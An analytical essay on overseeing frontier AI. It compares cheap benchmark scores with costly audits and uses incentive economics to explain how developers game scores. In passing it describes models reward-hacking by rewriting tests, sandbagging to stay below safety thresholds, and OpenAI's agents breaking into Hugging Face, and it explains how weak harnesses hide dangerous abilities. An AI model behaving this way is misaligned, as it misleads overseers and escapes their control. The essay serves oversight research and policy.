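# Costly Audits and Cheap Benchmark Scores in the Oversight of Frontier AI

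## What overseers can see, and what it costs them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Much of what matters about such a system is known only inside the company, including what went into its training, how it behaves without its safeguards, and what worried staff before release. People outside still have to make decisions about it. They can read test scores, which cost them almost nothing, or pay for an auditor to investigate inside the company.

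An overseer is anyone who must judge a developer or its model from outside the team that built it. Overseers include regulators, government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, insurers, large customers, and the developer's own board. The board is inside the company, but most of what it knows comes from the team's own reports, so it has much the same problem as a regulator.

Overseers make decisions about release, access, sanctions and purchase. Before a release, developers go through rounds of testing and fixing, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The developer usually makes the final decision, but outsiders can change what it releases. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute and its American counterpart found safety problems in unreleased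 models, which the developers then addressed. Access decisions determine who may use which abilities. If a model tests as very capable at hacking or biology, the public may get only a version that refuses certain requests. Sanctions come later. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Purchase decisions are the most ordinary. A bank chooses a model for its programmers, a ministry writes a tender, and an insurer sets a premium or declines to cover AI.

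### How a score comes about

An indicator is a cheap, standardised measure that an overseer uses in place of inspection, and in AI the usual one is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. One benchmark might consist of 500 real software faults, each with the surrounding code. A language model can't open a file or run a program on its own, so it takes the benchmark through a set of software, prompts and tools called a harness. The harness passes the model each fault report, runs the commands the model writes, and ends the attempt when time runs out. A grader then marks the result. For software, the grader is often a set of automatic tests that the repaired program has to pass. For a multiple-choice question, it checks the answer against the key, and for an essay it may be a second AI model with a marking scheme. The score is the share of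 tasks for which the grader accepts the result.

A score of 60% therefore describes a model, a harness and a grader together. The same model might score 60% with one attempt at each fault and 75% with five, if a fault counts as repaired when any attempt works. Both scores are correct, but a buyer who sees only the 75% will probably think the model is better than it is. Developers publish such results in a "system card", a report released with a new model, and NPR notes that these reports can give little detail about how the developer got the results.

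Overseers like a benchmark score because it costs them little and lets them rank one developer against another. It is less certain how much they can learn from it about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings.

### What an audit adds

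An audit is a costly inspection that checks a developer's claims using access to non-public models, records or staff. Brundage and colleagues put even a shallow one at $300,000 to $600,000, which they call a loose estimate. Audits and benchmarking overlap. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "audit" for any formalised evaluation process, which may well be a benchmark, and auditors also run benchmarks themselves. The difference is that auditors with enough access can control the conditions by choosing the model version and the harness, and can ask for records of what happened before they arrived.

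Access to internal versions matters because a developer rarely has just one model. It has checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), variants for particular customers, research models that are never sold, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The flagship model's score can be accurate even when nobody outside the company has tested a riskier version.

Training data can show whether the model was trained on the benchmark's questions, and test logs can show how many times the developer ran the benchmark before publishing a result. Brundage and colleagues describe a moderate-assurance audit, which takes months and in which auditors rerun a sample of the developer's internal evaluations. They expect it to expose cherry-picked results, but not hidden training runs or a long and careful effort at concealment.

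Interviews with employees help auditors work out what to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". She complained that none of the outside assessors OpenAI had just invited in could read the company's internal messages.

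In practice, inspectors tend to get only some of this access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from December 2026. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the raw reasoning text that models write before they answer, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides on any further access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff's access is not comparable to an employee's.

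An overseer who reads someone else's findings may struggle to tell how thorough the inspection was. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 on how fully each described the conditions of the evaluation. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for the access and resources they had and 0.15 for who selected and paid them. These scores measure reporting, so a low one doesn't mean the testing was poor, but readers often can't distinguish a thorough inspection from a benchmark run.

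### Gaming and its lookalikes

Gaming an indicator means raising or lowering it without a matching change in what overseers use it to measure. A developer games a programming benchmark if it trains a model on the answers, because the score rises but the model doesn't get better at programming. Raising the score by improving the model's programming is not gaming, even if the developer did it to get a higher score.

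Measurement error also separates a score from the truth, but it does so by chance and is as likely to hurt the developer as to help it. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, independently, its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. One run might give 58% and the next 62% without any cheating. But a developer that runs the benchmark twenty times and publishes only the best result can expect to report about 64%, because the expected maximum of twenty such runs is a little under two standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the best run is gaming even if each run was honest, and an overseer could detect it only from the test logs.

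A model can also inflate a score without any help from its developer. If its task is to make failing tests pass, it may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. The result may mislead the developer as much as anyone, in which case it would be odd to accuse the developer of gaming. The accusation becomes reasonable if its staff read the transcripts, saw what the model did, and published the score anyway. Overseers can't tell from the score what the developer knew, but they can sometimes find out from records and interviews.

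### Up for customers, down for overseers

Customers want capable models, so a developer gains when scores for programming or reasoning look high. Overseers who worry about harm look instead at how much a model could help somebody attack a network or make a pathogen, how often it deceives its users, and how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. On these measures, the developer gains from a low danger score or a high safety score, since either may help it avoid a delay or a restriction. Deliberately underperforming on a test to stay below a safety threshold is called sandbagging.

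A developer can easily lower a model's danger score by allowing it only one attempt, giving it poor tools, stopping it early, or testing the version with safeguards on. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets the same zero as one that can't answer it, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have variants with minimal safeguards. A developer can also raise a safety score by training the model to refuse the specific requests on a well-known list, but the model will look safe only until someone rephrases them.

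The same skill is often both a selling point and a hazard, as with finding flaws in software. A developer might test that skill with a strong harness for the sales material and a weaker one for the risk assessment. An overseer would have reason to ask about a large gap between the two results, although it could have an innocent cause, such as different teams with different budgets.

Scores that understate a dangerous ability seem more worrying than scores that overstate a useful one. A customer who buys an overrated programming model will probably notice within weeks, but an understated ability to attack networks may stay hidden until somebody misuses it. Ordinary use is therefore a much weaker check for overseers on danger scores than for buyers on capability scores.

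### Two hard cases

Training a model on the exact test questions is plainly gaming, but most training is far less blatant. Developers train models on programming tasks because customers want programming, and many of those tasks will resemble the ones in a programming benchmark. To tell whether a gain is real, overseers can write fresh tasks of the same kind, which the developer can't have seen, and check whether the gain carries over. If the benchmark score has risen from 60% to 80% and the score on fresh tasks has risen from 60% to 78%, nearly all the improvement is real. If the score on fresh tasks has risen only to 63%, most of the gain is specific to the benchmark.

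That test only partly settles whether a gain is real, because the answer also depends on what the overseer uses the score for and what the developer claims it shows. A model could get much better at repairing short, well-described faults, including new ones, and no better at designing a large program. Its score would then be accurate as a measure of fault repair but inflated as a measure of software engineering. The developer may have done nothing except train on what was easy to mark, which is hard to call gaming unless the developer also promotes the score as a measure of software engineering.

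The other hard case arises when a developer tries ten harnesses and publishes the best result. If the winning harness comes with the product, the customer gets roughly the performance that the score indicates, and the search was ordinary engineering. If it makes fifty attempts at each task at a cost no customer would pay, or contains hints that fit only this benchmark, the score rises without any improvement in the product. A developer can also mislead by comparing its own model in a tuned harness with a rival's in a plain one.

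Searching for the harness that gives the highest score can mislead a customer, but it is what a safety overseer needs when testing for dangerous capabilities. A determined attacker will also look for the best harness, so the overseer should want the strongest one that anybody can build, and Brundage and colleagues ask for methods sufficient to bring out a model's true capabilities. A weak harness can make a model look safer than it is. Disclosing the harness helps both customers and overseers, provided that they look beyond the headline score.

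### How often, when, with what warning and how far back

People who call for "regular" or "surprise" audits often conflate four properties that can vary separately. The audit rate is the probability that an overseer audits a given developer in a given quarter. Predictability is how well the developer can anticipate the date. An audit every March and an audit on a random day each year happen equally often, but a developer can prepare for the March one. Notice is the time between the warning and the auditors' arrival, and even an audit on a random date may come with three weeks' notice. Look-back is how far into the past the auditors can see through records that the developer cannot alter.

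An unannounced audit is one whose date the developer does not learn in advance, even if it knows how often audits come. Few existing proposals rely on such audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest annual or semiannual reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, further reviews after events such as a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. A developer can predict the annual reviews, and it can also predict the release reviews because it sets the release date. Regular unannounced inspections appear only at the highest of the paper's four levels of assurance, a level Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible in January 2026. In testing before a release, the evaluators are currently the ones who get short notice. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' warning.

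Anthropic has given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and much the same access as its own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company likens this to the resident examiners whom regulators post in the largest banks. Evaluators permanently based on site don't need to keep the date of a visit secret, but their findings still depend on what they are allowed to access.

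Access to past records can partly make up for a lack of surprise in audits. If auditors can only test the current model, a developer that knows they come in March can game its scores for eleven months and tidy up in February. Tidying up achieves little if auditors can also read a year of unaltered logs. But records are useful only if auditors have time to go through them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated and had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

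Whether infrequent audits are enough for an overseer depends on three questions, each building on the one before. Why do overseers rely on benchmark scores when they know they would learn more from an audit? How does that reliance lead developers to game the scores? Can infrequent, unannounced audits keep gaming rare, even when developers can guess roughly when the next one is due?

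## Why the cost of audits leads overseers to rely on scores

Nobody appears to have published the fee for a particular frontier AI audit, and developers and evaluators usually sign confidential contracts. The best public figures are loose estimates from Brundage and colleagues, which range from $300,000 to several million dollars a year. A company that trains frontier models can afford even the upper end, but the fee is only part of the cost, and the rest probably does more to keep audits rare.

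### What an audit uses up

Much of the fee presumably pays for specialists, who are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people outside the companies worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has completed more than 40 model assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That count doesn't measure how deep each assessment went.

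These specialists can't easily replace one another, since an expert on pathogens may know little about network security. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because any role without one can't be audited. That seems right for an audit of a whole company, but an overseer who only wants to know how many times a developer ran a benchmark could do this with far fewer people.

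Protecting a developer's secrets makes audits more expensive, because auditors who can see a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its training data could leak them. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. They suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, on monitored devices, or in "clean rooms", isolated environments like those companies use when negotiating mergers. Building and staffing these adds to the cost of an audit. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. There is no public estimate of what secure access would cost for a full-sized model.

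Auditors also need computing power to run the model many times, often with several harnesses. Outside auditors generally have much smaller computing budgets than the developer, which may also cap the number of requests they can send. If the developer updates the model during the audit, the auditors may have to discard their results and start again. No auditor appears to have published how much it spent on computing, but the benchmark costs below give some idea of the scale.

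Delay may well be the largest cost to the developer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates audits of models as more costly and more disruptive to releases than audits of governance or of the systems around a model. It cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A three-week audit that had to finish before release would take up about a fifth of that interval. If a new model brought in an extra $5 million a day, a three-week delay would postpone $105 million of sales, about 200 times the fee for a $500,000 audit. The real loss would be smaller, because some customers would wait and auditors can work alongside the developer's own testers. But permanently losing even a tenth of those sales would cost the developer about twenty times the fee.

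These costs recur. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Even one shallow audit per major release would mean about three audits a year for each developer, with annual fees of $0.9 million to $1.8 million.

Liability can also raise the price of an audit, because a developer whose share price falls after a critical report might sue the auditor, who usually has far less money. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need inspection, and they propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Too much protection would also be a problem. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. There are no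 public figures for how much liability adds to the price of an AI audit.

### Four levels of assurance

The more certain an overseer needs to be, the more demanding the audit has to be. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. Higher levels require more time and access, and the auditors take less on trust.

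| Level | Time | What auditors get | What they can still miss | Loose cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, its reasoning text, some internal documents, written assurances from the company | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
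| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including their weights, training data, internal safety communications, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, short-notice access to sites and staff | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

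At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities but largely believe what the company tells them. They would typically conclude that they found no evidence, in three weeks, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They check that the model they examined is the one the public uses and investigate whether it is underperforming on tests.

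AAL-3 requires continuous monitoring of the company's models and computing use, and someone other than the developer must pay. A typical conclusion would be that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. At AAL-4, several independent teams assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. They take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for cases such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

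They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027, both only with enough investment.

An overseer worried about gaming needs a more expensive audit than the headline price of $300,000 buys. Gaming is usually deliberate, and an AAL-1 audit can't detect deliberate concealment. The cheapest audit with a reasonable chance of exposing a cherry-picked score is at AAL-2, which costs $1 million or more.

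### Who pays for a cheap score

Benchmark scores are cheap compared with audits, but they are getting more expensive to produce at the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines token prices (what providers charge per unit of text) with records of how much text models read and wrote during benchmark runs. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks, one each for science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

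Both trends can hold because better results take more computation. If a unit of computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new record-setting run costs ten times as much as the last. Gundlach and colleagues report that running the software benchmark on some models now costs thousands of dollars, and that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. The rate of increase is uncertain because it was estimated from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

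Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a more recent figure of roughly $20,000 for a run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for a score of 3%. An AAL-1 audit would cost 15 to 30 times as much as this run, and an AAL-2 audit at least 50 times as much.

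The $300 limit keeps the cost down, but it also affects the score. Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, bringing its total spending to over $220,000. Astra then solved three more problems, each at a cost of more than $300. Epoch AI rightly leaves these out of the score, since the other models didn't get the extra attempts. But if the tasks had been cyberattacks instead of theorems, an overseer who saw only the benchmark result would have missed three of the five that the model could carry out.

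Overseers seldom notice what benchmarks cost because others pay for them. Developers usually run benchmarks on their own models, and grants and industry money fund the benchmark makers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI is also the only buyer so far of the programs that check answers to a newer set of open problems. The main expense for the newer set is paying mathematicians. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a philanthropic grant of $70,000 to improve the original benchmark. Once a score is public, any number of overseers can use it without paying. Even if a hundred overseers split the cost of a $20,000 run, each would pay only $200.

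An audit could work the same way if the developer paid and the auditor published. Illinois has moved in this direction. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, from 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the state's AI safety act. Other overseers could then use an audit they hadn't paid for, although it would cover compliance with the act and not necessarily what they need to know. Confidentiality also limits sharing. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and a summary to everyone else. They also worry that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could fund audits instead, but there is little evidence on how well those arrangements work.

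### The overseer's choice

An overseer deciding whether to pay for an audit can compare what it would gain in accuracy with what it would spend. Let *e*ₛ be the chance of a wrong decision when it relies on the score, *e*ₐ the chance when it relies on an audit, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *C* the cost of the audit. An audit is worth paying for when

(*e*ₛ − *e*ₐ) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the score leads to a wrong decision 10% of the time and an audit 4% of the time. A wrong decision costs 50 and an audit costs 5. The audit's benefit is (0.10 − 0.04) × 50 = 3, which is less than 5, so the overseer should use the score even though it knows the audit is more accurate.

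Now suppose developers notice that the overseer relies on the score and start gaming it, raising the score's error rate to 20%. The benefit of an audit becomes (0.20 − 0.04) × 50 = 8, which is more than the audit costs. With these costs, the overseer should switch to audits once the score's error rate passes 14%. But it may not know when that happens, because an overseer that never audits has little to compare the scores with. It may go on assuming an error rate of 10% until some of its decisions turn out badly.

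The result also depends on which audit the overseer buys. If one unit is $100,000, the audit in the example costs $500,000, which is an AAL-1 price. But an AAL-1 audit would probably not keep its error rate at 4% once developers were hiding things. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost 10 units, more than the benefit of 8, so the overseer would keep using a score it knew developers had gamed. The deeper audit would be worth buying only if the overseer had more than $6.25 million at stake.

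An audit may also be worth buying for overseers as a group but not for any one of them. Suppose an audit costs 5 and ten customers would each gain 3 from it. Together they would gain 30, but none of them would buy it alone, and each would prefer that another did. This is a good argument for making audits compulsory or paying for them collectively. With a regulator, most of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people, so it will audit too little if it counts only the harm to its own budget and reputation.

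The rule assumes that the overseer acts on what the audit finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* gives some reason to doubt this. It collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 211 findings of possible safety hazards in identifiable models or developers. It documents some response from policymakers to 40 of these findings, and only one response was binding. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked a specific, proportionate response to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, and many of the reports were not audits with deep access. Still, if an overseer would act on only half of the errors that an audit corrects, the benefit in the second example falls from 8 to 4, and the audit is no longer worth buying.

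### Comparability and the auditor's discretion

Besides costing less, scores are easier to compare than audits, because auditors choose what to look at and how seriously to take it. Brundage and colleagues, who want many more audits, concede that assessors currently use such different methods that comparing their results can be meaningless. This discretion also gives developers a reason to shop around for a lenient auditor. Scholl compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating of its loans could go to a more compliant competitor. He expects auditors competing for AI developers' business to favour speed and low cost over safety.

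This objection is serious, and the overseer's rule can account for it. If a compliant auditor's error rate is 12% instead of 4%, the benefit in the second example falls to (0.20 − 0.12) × 50 = 4, and even a gamed score is the better choice. An overseer should therefore care a lot about who chooses and pays the auditor.

But scores involve discretion too. Epoch AI asked one mathematician, Thomas Bloom, to pick his favourite unsolved Erdős problems, and calls the approach highly subjective. This is less worrying because Bloom chose the problems before anyone knew which models would do well. Auditors can get some of the same protection by writing down their questions and pass marks before they start. Scores are also less comparable than they look when each developer runs the benchmark itself, with its own harness and budget.

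The greater weakness of a fixed test is that developers know what to prepare for. They can't prepare as easily for an auditor who is free to depart from the list and follow up on something odd, though that freedom makes findings harder to compare across auditors. Comparability probably matters more to a customer choosing between two programming models, but a regulator deciding whether a developer has hidden a dangerous ability would be making a mistake to give up the auditor's freedom for a clear ranking.

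### Inspecting only when the report warrants it

An overseer might hope to save money by using the score to decide when to audit. Robert Townsend introduced a well-known economic model of this idea in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). One party knows how well a venture has done and reports the result to a second party, who can verify it only by paying for an inspection. Townsend asked which reports the second party should inspect.

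For example, a lender might be owed 110 by a business whose earnings only the owner can see. If the owner pays 110, the lender doesn't inspect. If the owner claims to have earned only 70, the lender pays for an inspection and takes whatever the business has earned, up to 110. An owner who earned 150 gains nothing by claiming 70, because the inspection would expose the lie. An owner who earned 70 can't claim to have earned more than 110, because that would mean paying 110. The lender therefore gets honest reports and pays for inspections only when the owner reports earnings below 110.

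An overseer that audited AI models with high danger scores and released those with low scores would reverse Townsend's logic. His lender inspects when the borrower makes a claim that would reduce his repayment, and the comparable claim in AI is a low danger score, which would let the developer avoid an audit. The borrower makes his claim believable by paying 110, but the developer doesn't have to give up anything to support a low score. It can get one for a dangerous model by using a weak harness or stopping the test early. The overseer would then spend its audit budget on developers who had tested thoroughly and reported bad news, which would discourage thorough testing.

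Auditing every model with a reassuringly low score would remove the incentive to report a falsely low one, but if most scores are reassuring, it would lose most of the saving from relying on scores. Townsend saw that inspecting reports chosen at random can cost less than inspecting every report of a given kind. If overseers audited low scores at random, a developer with a falsely low score would risk an audit, even though most low scores would not lead to one.

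## Theory: how reliance on a score produces gaming

An overseer that relies on a score gives developers a reason to put effort into raising it, and they have to take that effort from other work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) set out the economic model that researchers have since adapted to AI benchmarks. One of its examples was a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

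### Rewarding one task out of two

In the model, a principal (an employer, or here an overseer) wants several things from an agent (a worker, or here a developer). The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. The principal sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pays a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of signal. The agent increases its effort on a task until the burden of one more unit equals the extra reward it brings. Tasks compete when more effort on one makes further effort on the other more burdensome, as when the same engineers do both.

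Suppose a developer puts effort *t*₁ into the kind of task a benchmark contains and *t*₂ into something no benchmark measures, such as reliability over long jobs. Its expected score is *t*₁, and each unit of score brings it a reward *a* through sales and lighter oversight. Each unit of either kind of work is also worth 6 to the developer for other reasons, such as reputation. The developer chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

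(6 + *a*)*t*₁ + 6*t*₂ − ½*t*₁² − ½*t*₂² − ½*t*₁*t*₂.

The last term makes the tasks compete. Setting the gain from one more unit equal to its cost gives 6 + *a* = *t*₁ + ½*t*₂ for the measured task and 6 = *t*₂ + ½*t*₁ for the other. The solution is *t*₁ = 4 + 4*a*/3 and *t*₂ = 4 − 2*a*/3. If the overseer values measured work at 1 per unit and unmeasured work at 3, a stronger reward has these effects:

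| Reward per unit of score (*a*) | Expected score (*t*₁) | Unmeasured work (*t*₂) | Value to the overseer (*t*₁ + 3*t*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The score triples while the value falls by a quarter. The developer hasn't cheated, since the measured work is worth something. If that work consisted of memorising test questions, and so was worth nothing, the value would fall from 12 to 6 to 0, and the developer would be gaming the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils answers to the state tests to improve her own rating. They note that the same mathematics can describe an agent who wastes resources manipulating a measure.

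For an agent that doesn't mind risk, the best reward in their formula equals the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. "Best" takes into account both the overseer's benefits and the developer's costs. In the example, each additional unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, so the best reward is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½. A negative reward wouldn't work, because the developer could lower its score without effort, so the best practical reward is zero. The principal may therefore do best to give no reward for a desirable activity, even one it can measure perfectly.

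Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for this in how firms pay people. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Under the model, paying those managers based on sales would tempt them to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. The pattern could also have other causes.

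An employer can switch to fixed pay if performance pay does harm. An AI overseer has much less control, because customers and investors provide a large part of the reward for a high score. Developers would still want high scores even if a regulator ignored benchmarks completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could likewise set up a safety team whose pay doesn't depend on scores, but the developer's managers would still decide how many people and how much computing power the team gets.

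### Why a good correlation isn't enough

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) examines contracts that reward an agent for something other than the principal's objective. It finds that they generally fail to give ideal incentives, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. How well they work depends on whether the agent's actions change the measure and the value to the principal in the same proportions. An overseer therefore has reason to doubt a benchmark even if past models with higher scores also did better work, because that correlation may only reflect the actions people took before anyone rewarded the score.

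Suppose a unit of general training raises a model's value by 5 and its score by 3, while a unit of test preparation raises the score by 4 and adds nothing to the value. If developers have done no test preparation so far, value and score have been perfectly correlated. Once developers are rewarded for the score, a unit of test preparation earns more than a unit of training. If the cost of each activity rises with the square of the effort, a developer will do four units of preparation for every three of training.

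Even at the best reward rate, rewarding the score would give the overseer and the developer together only 36% of the net benefit they could get by rewarding value directly. This share is the square of 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of responses, (5, 0) for value and (3, 4) for the score. The overseer could not predict this loss from the past correlation between score and value, which was perfect.

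Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion, which is the mismatch just described, and their risk, which comes from noise in the measure. A benchmark with thousands of public questions has little noise but may be badly distorted, and adding more questions of the same kind would reduce only the noise. A trial on thirty fresh tasks is noisier, but a developer can't easily prepare for it except by making the model better.

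### Goodhart's law and its varieties

The popular form of this idea is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual wording: once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This is too strong as a universal law, since a measure stays good if the easiest way to raise it is to do the job better. It also gives little information about how a measure fails, which an overseer needs to know to choose a remedy.

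When a developer shifts effort away from unmeasured work, the overseer can try to measure more of that work. More kinds of test won't help much if the developer is selecting lucky results, but a full record of its attempts will. A measure can also work over a limited range and fail beyond it. For example, raters may prefer a full paragraph to a one-word answer, but a developer that trains for high ratings can end up with answers longer than readers want.

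A developer can also meet a pass mark by combining models that each fail it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies regulators who can see only a model's outputs. For example, a rule might require 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model gets 95% for the first group and 50% for the second, and another gets the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of the two with equal probability averages 72.5% for both groups and passes without improving either model.

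Singh and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a regulator can keep out every failing provider and keep every compliant one only if every random mixture of failing models also fails (there is a further technical condition). Rules with several separate pass marks often don't meet this requirement on mixtures. Whether the mixture is gaming depends on the purpose of the rule. The average accuracy of 72.5% is genuine, but an overseer that wanted one model to work for everybody would still have been misled.

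### Choosing the weights when developers respond

Most benchmark scores count every question equally. Haupt and colleagues ask how a designer should weight the questions, knowing that developers will put their effort where the weights make it pay. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The designer publishes the weights, a developer chooses how to train, and society benefits from the resulting performance. For a benchmark with a single question and a single training activity, the best weight is

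*v* = *xw* / (*x* + *rs*),

where *w* is the social value of doing better on the question, *x* is how easily training improves performance, *r* is the developer's dislike of risk, and *s* is the noise in the result. With *w* and *x* both equal to 1, the weight is 0.8 if *rs* is 0.25, but only 0.2 if *rs* is 4. Noise makes training for that question a gamble, so putting more weight on it exposes the developer to more risk for the same expected improvement. The formula for many questions, *v* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*, has the same form. The matrix *M* records how far training for one question also improves others, and Σ records the noise.

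Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, ease of improvement and noise for questions from several standard tests. They based value on a survey of what 1,500 workers wanted AI to do. By that standard, every mathematics question in their comparison was worse than at least one general-knowledge question, though they acknowledge that social welfare includes more than workers' wishes.

Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, was the cheapest way to improve on half the questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, was cheapest for about a third, and pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, for only 14%. The questions where pretraining was cheapest cost a median of 29 times as much to improve on as those where fine-tuning was cheapest. Developers scored on a plain average would therefore favour whatever fine-tuning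 can fix. These estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters, and the noise estimates from models with 410 million, so they may not hold for frontier systems.

An overseer worried about gaming should be careful with this advice, because the model treats a better result on a question as valuable in itself, so a developer that trained on leaked answers would appear to have done some good. The formula also gives more weight to questions where results are easier to improve. With *w* and *rs* both equal to 1, the weight is 0.5 when *x* is 1 and 0.8 when *x* is 4. That makes sense when results are easy to improve because the skill is easy to teach, but if the answer has leaked, the question should get no weight.

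One question in the data, about performing tricks with trained dogs, was among the cheaper ones to improve, at an estimated $385 for a 10% gain through fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples were all mathematics and can hardly have taught the model about dogs, so it may have got better at handling the question format, or the gain may have been chance (this estimate is very uncertain). The weights seem useful for directing honest effort, but an overseer would first have to remove the questions on which scores can rise without a gain in ability.

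### What a limited evaluation leaves out

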